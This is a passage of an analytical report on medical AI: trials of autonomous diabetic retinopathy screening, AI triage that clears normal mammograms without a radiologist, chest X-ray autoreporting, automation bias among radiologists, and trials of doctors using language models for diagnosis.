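*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The system's operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took a second set of photographs of each patient with better equipment, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers graded this second set without knowing the program's answer. An additional scan measured the thickness of the retina.

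Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 852 received a grade from the experts:

| Experts' grade | Program refers | Program clears | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 10 | 208 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 23 | 644 |

Among the 819 patients with a result, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7% after a statistical correction (87.4% and 89.5% before it). The other 33 patients, or 4%, were ungradable. If all 33 saw a specialist, 88% of the people with disease would reach one, and 86% of the people without it would avoid an unnecessary visit. Deferring the ungradable patients to a specialist changed the results little because there were few of them.

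Sensitivity and specificity exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, but sensitivity did so only narrowly. Its confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The 25 missed patients mostly had less advanced disease, and the program caught all 16 proliferative cases. The thickness scan and the photographs together identified 51 patients whose disease threatened their sight, and the program missed 4 of them.

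About 27% of the patients the system referred had no more than mild disease. That share would be higher in most clinics, because the researchers recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. If 10% of patients had more than mild disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of all referrals would be false alarms.

Specialists can do worse than the program. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale, though those studies examined other patients, so the comparison is rough. A nearly identical version of the program had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial partly to the novice photographers and partly to the stricter standard, since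 the experts in the laboratory study had graded the same images as the program. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the locked program and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

### Access and specialists' time

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a program relieves a shortage. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI exam during their diabetes appointment or a referral and education about eye exams (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*). Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the other group within six months. Having the camera in the building almost guarantees such a result, but that convenience is the technology's main benefit.

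The follow-up results are less impressive. Of the 25 young people with a positive AI result, 16 saw an eye specialist. Specificity was 78.9% when checked against a retina specialist's review, so about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The FDA had cleared the program only for people aged 22 and over, and the disease is rarer in the young.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) measured how AI screening affected specialists' productivity at an overcrowded eye clinic in Bangladesh. The researchers randomly assigned 105 clinic days to either use the AI result or ignore it. On days that used it, patients without symptoms whom the program cleared went home without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist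 hour on those days, against 1.14 on the others, a gain of 40%.

The three specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour under both arrangements, so the whole gain came from the 331 patients whom the program handled alone. This is direct evidence that relief from a shortage comes from letting a model decide some cases, as the radiologists' experience with advisory AI suggested. It is weaker evidence of better health, because the number of eye treatments scheduled per day did not rise. A clinic that books appointments would gain only if it added patients to the schedule.

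All three studies have authors affiliated with the manufacturer. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a larger trial of AI screening, funded by charities and published in 2026, which included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Among those who needed a specialist, 35.9% of the AI group saw one within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the group whose photographs went to a hospital grader. The AI group also went sooner, after an average of 10.9 days instead of 36.9.

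Part of this difference may be due to the counselling that followed the result. Health workers spoke to the AI group face to face the same day, while the others got a phone call weeks later. Human graders who answered within minutes might achieve much the same, but Tanzania doesn't have enough of them. Even in the AI group, nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist hadn't seen one after eight weeks.

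### Accuracy and uptake in routine use

The manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). The number of patients examined can still be small, as one US hospital group's experience with AI cameras suggests. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that Mass General Brigham installed such cameras in 20 clinics over three years. Each clinic had at least 500 patients with diabetes, but together they performed just over 4,000 exams, or about 200 per clinic.

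The cameras produced a usable image in only 72% of those exams, and 18% were positive. Counting both unusable images and positive results, between 41% and 46% of patients would need a specialist, depending on whether the 18% refers to gradable exams or all exams. The trial's ungradable share of 4% depended on patience and eye drops. Almost a quarter of its participants needed the drops to get a result, so a clinic that skipped them could expect an ungradable share close to Mass General Brigham's.

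Accuracy also varies widely between products. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 evaluation of eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits in London. Their sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. They wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the visits where the patient had no retinopathy. In England, the best system would spare human graders 77% of visits and the worst only 26%. In an earlier test of seven systems on US veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A hospital therefore can't rely on the IDx-DR trial as evidence that a competitor's product is accurate.

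A low ungradable share does not prove that a system works well either, because the system may be grading photographs that a person would reject. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), an Indian study of 343 people, the AI graded 99.5% of eyes, so failed photographs rarely inconvenienced anyone. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable (21 had cataracts), but the AI rejected only about 8% of these. Its sensitivity was 78.9% for disease that needed referral and 26.5% for swelling at the centre of the retina.

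### Google's system in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of Google's retinopathy system at eleven clinics in Thailand, based on observation and interviews with nurses. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to an ophthalmologist, often several weeks' worth at once. Results usually took another one to two weeks, and the AI was supposed to give them on the spot.

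When the system worked, it saved time. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients without a result had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses lost time retaking and editing photographs, and some of the rejected ones showed eyes that looked healthy to them. They also had to upload the images over slow connections. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

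This is consistent with the system's laboratory accuracy. An earlier test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), measured how often the model was right on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of which were gradable. If a model is right about 95% of the patients whose photographs it can read, but can't read the photographs of one patient in five, only 76% of all patients get a correct answer.

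The quality threshold was there for safety, since a model trained on sharp images may misread blurred ones. Lowering it would have reduced the extra journeys but probably increased errors, as the Indian results suggest. The bigger flaw was what happened after a photograph was rejected. Previously, a specialist looked at the emailed photograph and decided whether the patient needed to travel. Now patients had to travel whenever their photograph was rejected, so deferral put a greater burden on them than the process it replaced.

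Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme from December 2018 to March 2020. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the study couldn't show how much specialist time the system would save on its own. Staff widened some patients' pupils. They also got immediate feedback on image quality, which reduced the share of ungradable images, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* (2025). The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Even so, Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share of images rejected in this study, and the programme referred 31.5% of patients, some only because of a bad photograph.

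### Why this task suits automation

Retinopathy screening determines only whether a patient has more than mild disease. Researchers can check the result against an established grading scale, which is a clearer standard than most high-stakes decisions have. The scale still leaves some room for disagreement. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports that in a Dutch study, the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard.

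A false alarm usually leads to a visit to an eye specialist. The FDA considered this a minor risk, because people with diabetes should have a yearly eye exam anyway. This is less harmful than surgery or a wrongful account ban, though the Thai patients' journeys show that the harm isn't always small. Missed cases are more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to catch it.

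According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA also expected some missed patients to be caught at their regular visit to an eye specialist. This part of its reasoning is weak, because the program exists precisely because so many patients skip that visit, and a negative result may give them another reason to skip it.

IDx-DR does not screen for other diseases that a specialist looking for retinopathy would notice. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program referred only 5 of them. This is a loss for people who would otherwise have seen a specialist, but not for those who would have had no exam.

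### Liability for a wrong result

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that if IDx-DR clears a patient who has the disease, the manufacturer is liable instead of the clinician. The review describes this arrangement as contractual and exceptional, so it depends on the company's agreements with its customers, and other manufacturers need not offer the same terms. A good argument for the arrangement is that family doctors can't check a retinal reading themselves, while the company controls the algorithm and its threshold.

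A contract between a company and a clinic does not by itself determine whom an injured patient can sue, and a company's promise to cover the program's errors would not necessarily cover the clinic's. Under the FDA's conditions, staff are responsible for using the right camera, retesting or referring anyone without a result, and telling patients to come back. If the program could not grade a patient's photograph, nobody sent a referral, and the patient went blind, the patient would have a complaint against the clinic even though the program worked as intended.

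## Breast cancer screening: letting AI clear normal mammograms

Patients cleared by IDx-DR at a family doctor's office would often otherwise have had no eye exam. In European breast screening, however, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so an AI that takes over some of this reading removes a check that women already have. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without any radiologist reading them.

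### From two readers to none

In the German programme, which screens women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists independently read four images per woman. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a senior colleague, and if the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for an ultrasound or other tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Radiologists recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on healthy women.

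AI was first used in breast cancer screening as decision support, in which both radiologists still read every image. Since the early 2000s, software has marked spots on mammograms for a radiologist to look at, and newer programs also rate how suspicious each spot is. According to Vara, the early programs marked too many harmless spots.

The next step was to replace one of the two radiologists with AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Eisemann and colleagues cite, one radiologist and an AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Vara obtained EU certification for an AI second reader in October 2025 (Vara, 2025). A UK trial is testing the same replacement with 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

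AI can also choose which mammograms need two readers. New Italian guidelines introduce this use, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* are more cautious. As of July 2026, they suggest having two readers with AI support and advise against a single reader with AI support. The guideline panel rated the evidence on both points as very low certainty.

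In all these arrangements, at least one person still reads every mammogram, so they can cut the number of readings by at most half. Autonomous triage, in which the AI reports some mammograms alone, doesn't have this limit.

### What Vara's software does alone

The certification covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The certification allows Vara to sell the software for this use across the EU, but national guidelines determine whether a screening programme may adopt it. Vara has not said which outside body assessed the product.

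Eisemann and colleagues describe an earlier version that sorted mammograms with two models, each scoring an exam from 0 (least suspicious) to 1. One model, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, tagged low-scoring exams as normal. The other, tuned to avoid false alarms, provided a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious exam harmless, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The developers set the two thresholds on past German mammograms so that about 60% of exams would count as normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. The remaining exams got no label.

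Under autonomous triage, the AI's "normal" tag becomes the final report, and every other exam goes to at least one radiologist. A programme that normally has two radiologists read each exam could therefore use only one for the exams the AI doesn't clear, which would further reduce the number of readings.

*Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a Vara press release republished by VI Partners, attributes the certification to a monitoring system called ATMON. Vara says ATMON sets the threshold separately at each site, then tracks changes in the mammography equipment, system health, daily performance signals, and rates of cancer detection and recall. If these measures leave defined limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require.

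These are company claims. Neither the press release nor Vara's longer post gives the limits, the rule for choosing a threshold, or the share of cancers the company would accept among cleared exams. Vara's figures for its share of Germany's organised screening also differ, with more than 50% in the press release and more than 60% in the post.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. A program called Transpara scored the mammograms of half the women and highlighted suspicious findings (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Exams scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The other women had ordinary double reading.

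| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the small rise in recalls could be due to chance. This reduction in readings is already close to 50%, the most possible if at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram.

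Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate was 12% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result rules out a large increase but doesn't establish a decrease. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" these cancers by 12% overstates the result.

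The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit, because sensitivity is calculated only from known cancers and rises even if the extra ones would never have caused symptoms. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The other extra cancers would have surfaced later or not at all. Many of them probably mattered, though, because 53 of the 76 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding breast tissue, and about half of the increase in non-invasive cancers was in high-grade ones.

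In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test autonomous triage. According to AJMC's *Change is Coming*, lead author Jessie Gommers says the results may justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload but don't support replacing radiologists.

### PRAIM: radiologists who could ignore the AI

Vara's certification is based mainly on PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, including Vara's co-founder Stefan Bunk. PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading. For each exam, each of the two radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer, which showed the "normal" tags and the safety net, or their usual software. At least one of them used Vara's viewer for 260,739 women, and neither did for 201,079.

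After statistical correction, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a difference of 17.6%. The AI group also had slightly fewer recalls. But more than half of the gain in detection depends on the correction, since the uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used Vara's viewer to read the exams tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the AI group with fewer cancers to find. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave more weight to readers who often used both viewers and balanced the groups by the AI's tag. The correction is reasonable because the cause of the bias is known, but randomisation would have made it unnecessary.

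About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and may never do so. Only later follow-up will show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

The AI tagged 262,055 exams as normal, 57% of the total. Radiologists also read these exams, recalled 3,067 of the women and found 45 cancers, 1.6% of the 2,881 in the study. If the "normal" tag had been final, screening would have missed these cancers and spared some 3,000 women a needless recall.

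The true number of visible cancers in this group may be higher, because the tag can affect how carefully radiologists look. They spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. Among exams tagged normal, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports that wrong AI advice can impair mammogram readers at every level of expertise, which would fit this gap. The gap could also exist because radiologists who noticed something odd switched to their usual software before filing the report. With 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, chance could also explain much of the difference.

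Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and its recall rate 15% lower. This supports autonomous triage, but the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams just as they did in the study.

### The closest test of autonomous triage

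A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to what Vara now offers. Transpara classed about two-thirds of the exams of 31,301 women as low-risk, and under the AI arrangement these counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

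Even there, no woman depended on the AI alone, because every exam also had ordinary double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. So in MASAI, PRAIM and the Córdoba trial, a person read every mammogram. These studies measure how well the AI sorts exams, but not how a screening service performs once radiologists stop seeing most normal ones.

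The share of cancers among the cleared exams also varies with the system and the threshold. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study that applied an AI to 30,724 past tomosynthesis (3D mammography) exams. Letting the AI sort them would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

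### 100,000 mammograms

In a hypothetical programme, 100,000 women have mammograms, and double reading would find 600 cancers. An AI clears 60,000 of the exams (60%), and these contain 6 of the 600 cancers (1%).

| | Double reading | AI clears 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Exams that nobody reads | 0 | 60,000 |
| Cancers in the unread exams | 0 | 6 |
| Cancers left for radiologists to find | 600 | 594 |

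Radiologists do 120,000 fewer readings, and 6 cancers they would have found are missed. At PRAIM's rate of 1.6%, 9 or 10 would be missed, and at the Norwegian study's rate of 2.7%, 16 would be.

Human readers miss far more than this. The German programme detected only 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. At that rate, a programme that finds 600 cancers misses about 250. Many of those were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed. But ecancer reports an estimate that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram, or 50 to 75 women in this example.

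This comparison shows that double reading is fallible, but the 6 missed cancers would still add to those that people miss. An AI can offset them by finding other cancers. In PRAIM, radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after a safety-net alert, or about 78 per 100,000 women. But a programme could get that benefit while radiologists still read every exam, so the case for leaving exams unread has to rest on the value of the time saved.

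Finding those 6 cancers takes 120,000 readings, or 20,000 per cancer. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged normal, so the readings would take about 1,300 hours. That is less than one full-time radiologist works in a year, because radiologists already read normal exams quickly. At PRAIM's average reading times, clearing 60% of exams would save a little under half of the reading time.

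Even so, the time could do more good if readers spent it on additional women. Double reading mammograms from 1,000 more women would find about 6 cancers and take 28 hours at PRAIM's speeds. Where a shortage of readers keeps a programme from inviting more women, leaving exams that AI labels normal unread could therefore prevent more deaths than it causes. Germany faces this choice as it extends the age limits for screening. The argument doesn't apply where the shortage is of scanners or staff for follow-up tests, or where a clinic uses the savings to cut its budget.

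### Errors that take years to surface

European guidelines suggest screening every two years between the ages of 50 and 69, so if the AI wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, the mistake may stay hidden until she finds a lump or returns for her next screening. Vara responds that ATMON monitors detection rates in the meantime, but there are mathematical limits to what this monitoring can reveal.

A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and would find about 144 cancers a year. If a fault raised the share of cancers that the AI clears from 1% to 5%, the site would find about 6 fewer cancers a year, but chance alone often moves the yearly total by 12 or more. Pooling data from many sites helps if they all have the same fault. Vara says its software is used for over 250,000 screenings a month, which is enough to reveal a nationwide drop of the same proportion within months, but a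 fault at one site would remain hard to detect.

Having radiologists recheck a random sample of cleared exams would not solve the problem either. In the 100,000-exam example, only one cleared exam in 10,000 contains a cancer they could find. If the typical site rechecked 5% of its cleared exams, it would read 720 a year and find such a cancer about once every 14 years. The sample could reveal a gross failure, but not a rise from 1% to 5%.

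The reliable way to check cleared exams is to match them against later cancer diagnoses, which takes years. PRAIM is well suited to this because the AI sorted every exam, including those in the group without AI support. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years, which can show how many interval cancers developed after a "normal" tag. That count would be better evidence about autonomous triage than the detection rates.

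### New scanners and rare cancers

A change of scanner is easier to notice than a few missed cancers, because it can shift the AI's scores for all women at once. If the AI usually clears 60% of a site's exams and the share jumps to 75% after an equipment change, software can raise an alarm within days. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a shift in a test of Google's system in the UK's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the cases differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset the threshold.

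A new threshold set for a specific device may still fail if the AI has had too little training on that device, according to the University of St.Gallen's summary of a study by Blum, Morant and colleagues. In the study, accuracy varied considerably between mammography devices, and performance remained poor on one device with unusual scores. If a new threshold fails, the safe response is to return to human reading, as Vara says ATMON does. A site that has already reassigned its radiologists would struggle to do this at short notice, because full double reading takes two and a half times as many readings as when the AI clears 60% of mammograms.

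Rare types of cancer are harder to monitor than scanners, because missing one of them barely changes the overall figures. PRAIM is somewhat concerning because its AI group had about 29% fewer grade 3 cancers, which have the most abnormal-looking cells and tend to grow fast. That result only just reached statistical significance, and the study compared many subgroups. In MASAI, by contrast, the AI group had fewer interval cancers other than the relatively slow-growing luminal A type (43, compared with 59 under double reading). Neither study was large enough to show whether AI misses more cancers of the rarest types.

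### Radiologists who see only the difficult exams

If the AI removes the easiest exams, cancer becomes more common among the exams radiologists read, rising in the example from 1 in 167 women to 1 in 67. Experiments with galaxy images suggest that people can become less accurate when the mix of cases changes, but this seems less likely here because 98.5% of the remaining mammograms would still be free of detectable cancer. A more plausible problem is that the remaining normal exams look less clearly normal than the ones the AI removed. Radiologists who rarely see an obviously healthy breast might start to recall more women. None of the three trials could test this, because their radiologists continued to read ordinary exams.

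Radiologists also need to read many mammograms to keep up their skill. The European guidelines suggest that each radiologist read between 3,500 and 11,000 a year, though the evidence for these numbers is weak. A radiologist who reads 7,000 now would drop to 2,800 if the AI cleared 60% of them. A programme can avoid this by having fewer people read more mammograms each, but then it has fewer trained readers to call on if the AI fails.

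In 2020, the two main American radiology organisations argued in a letter that autonomous AI was not ready, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They said that such systems had to be as safe as the doctors they replaced, take context into account and identify other findings. Trials since then have resolved much of the doubt about accuracy in breast screening, but a program that looks only for breast cancer will still miss anything else on the image. Alexander Katalinic, an author of PRAIM, told AuntMinnieEurope that the evidence now justifies giving up human double reading when AI is in use. MASAI provides good evidence for replacing one of the two radiologists, but the evidence for replacing both is weaker.

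### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

Vara's certificate is a first for breast imaging, but not for radiology. According to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, the company Oxipit announced EU clearance in 2022 for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist. Like Vara's software, ChestLink reports the images it classifies as normal and leaves the others to a radiologist.

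A normal chest X-ray report has to rule out many conditions, including pneumonia, a broken rib, a tumour and an enlarged heart, whereas a screening mammogram is used to look for one disease. But people usually have a chest X-ray because a doctor is investigating a symptom, and that doctor can order another test if the symptom persists. A woman at a breast screening has no symptoms, and no doctor is following her case after a normal result.

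## Trials of doctors working with AI advice

Most medical AI only advises doctors, who make the decisions. This is safer than using the model alone only if doctors correct more mistakes than they introduce.

Research on factories and aircraft gave reasons to doubt this long before anyone ran trials with doctors. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching for rare failures and taking over when one happens.

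By 1983, experiments had shown that even a motivated person can't watch attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't help, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from an automated system is also hard, because skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal.

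A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She recommended regular hands-on work or practice on simulators, and suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

A radiologist with AI advice is in a better position than someone monitoring a chemical plant, because the radiologist still examines every image. Bainbridge's argument applies more directly to a radiologist who only audits scans that an AI has cleared. But her concerns about attention and lost practice are also relevant when the AI only gives advice, and researchers have now tested both concerns.

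### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimate of how likely each finding was, some with the patient's history, and some with both. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

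The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the patient's history did improve it, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the correct answer by 4%. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, since their estimates were 18% closer to those predictions when they could see them. Seeing the predictions also made them take about 4% longer per case.

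Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. The predictions helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a finding out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two sources of evidence. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

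final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d.

An ideal radiologist would give full weight to the AI's advice (b = 1) and to their own judgement (d = 1), and would count only what the AI adds to what they already know. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

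Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The AI's output, taken on its own, would multiply the odds by 8. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 20%. If the AI's output was based on the same shadow, the chance is still 10%, and the radiologist has counted the shadow twice. If it was based on something the radiologist had overlooked, the chance is 47%, much higher than the radiologist's 20%. The same radiologist can therefore trust an AI too much on one scan and too little on another.

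### What happens when the advice is wrong

Two experiments with mammograms focused on wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested grade for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
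|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures probably overstate the problem in real clinics because, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the AI was simulated and its first ten suggestions were used to make it seem credible. The experiment also doesn't show how well the radiologists would have graded the same images without a suggestion.

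AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time when using AI. This supports one explanation for why radiologists in the German screening study found fewer cancers among exams they could see the AI had tagged normal.

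By contrast, when the AI wrongly marked the mammograms of healthy women, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Readers apparently dismissed many of the AI's marks but were reassured when it left no mark. The experiment deliberately included 28 cases out of 60 in which the AI was wrong, so it measures the harm from a mistake, not the overall effect of using the product.

### Doctors with and without a language model

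A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis from a written description of a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six such descriptions. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone.

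The trial is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old. Also, 16 of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 had used it less than once a month or never, while the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they used to test the model alone.

Trials published in 2026 found larger benefits. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. The paper also summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues of two ways of working with an AI.

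| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scoring differs between trials, so scores can only be compared within a row. In each row, the model alone did better than doctors with the model. Doctors in the two newer trials closed roughly half to two-thirds of the gap. The small difference in the 2024 trial could be due to chance.

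The main problem in the kidney trial was that doctors rejected good advice. Their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion right in 178 instances, and they corrected their answer in 85 of these. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include answers where GPT-5 was also right and so could not have misled the doctors, which means this low rate may understate automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes another randomised trial, in which doctors did follow a language model's wrong diagnoses.

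People who know least about the subject benefit most from AI advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the students' top diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, seeing a model's suggestions also removed the differences between junior doctors and consultants, though that study had only 28 doctors and five cases.

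All these trials used written cases, for which someone had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat clinicians in 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinician was experienced. Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference in specialists' notes on diagnosis, tests and treatment between consultations with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but the result would be the same if they had hardly read them.

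### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

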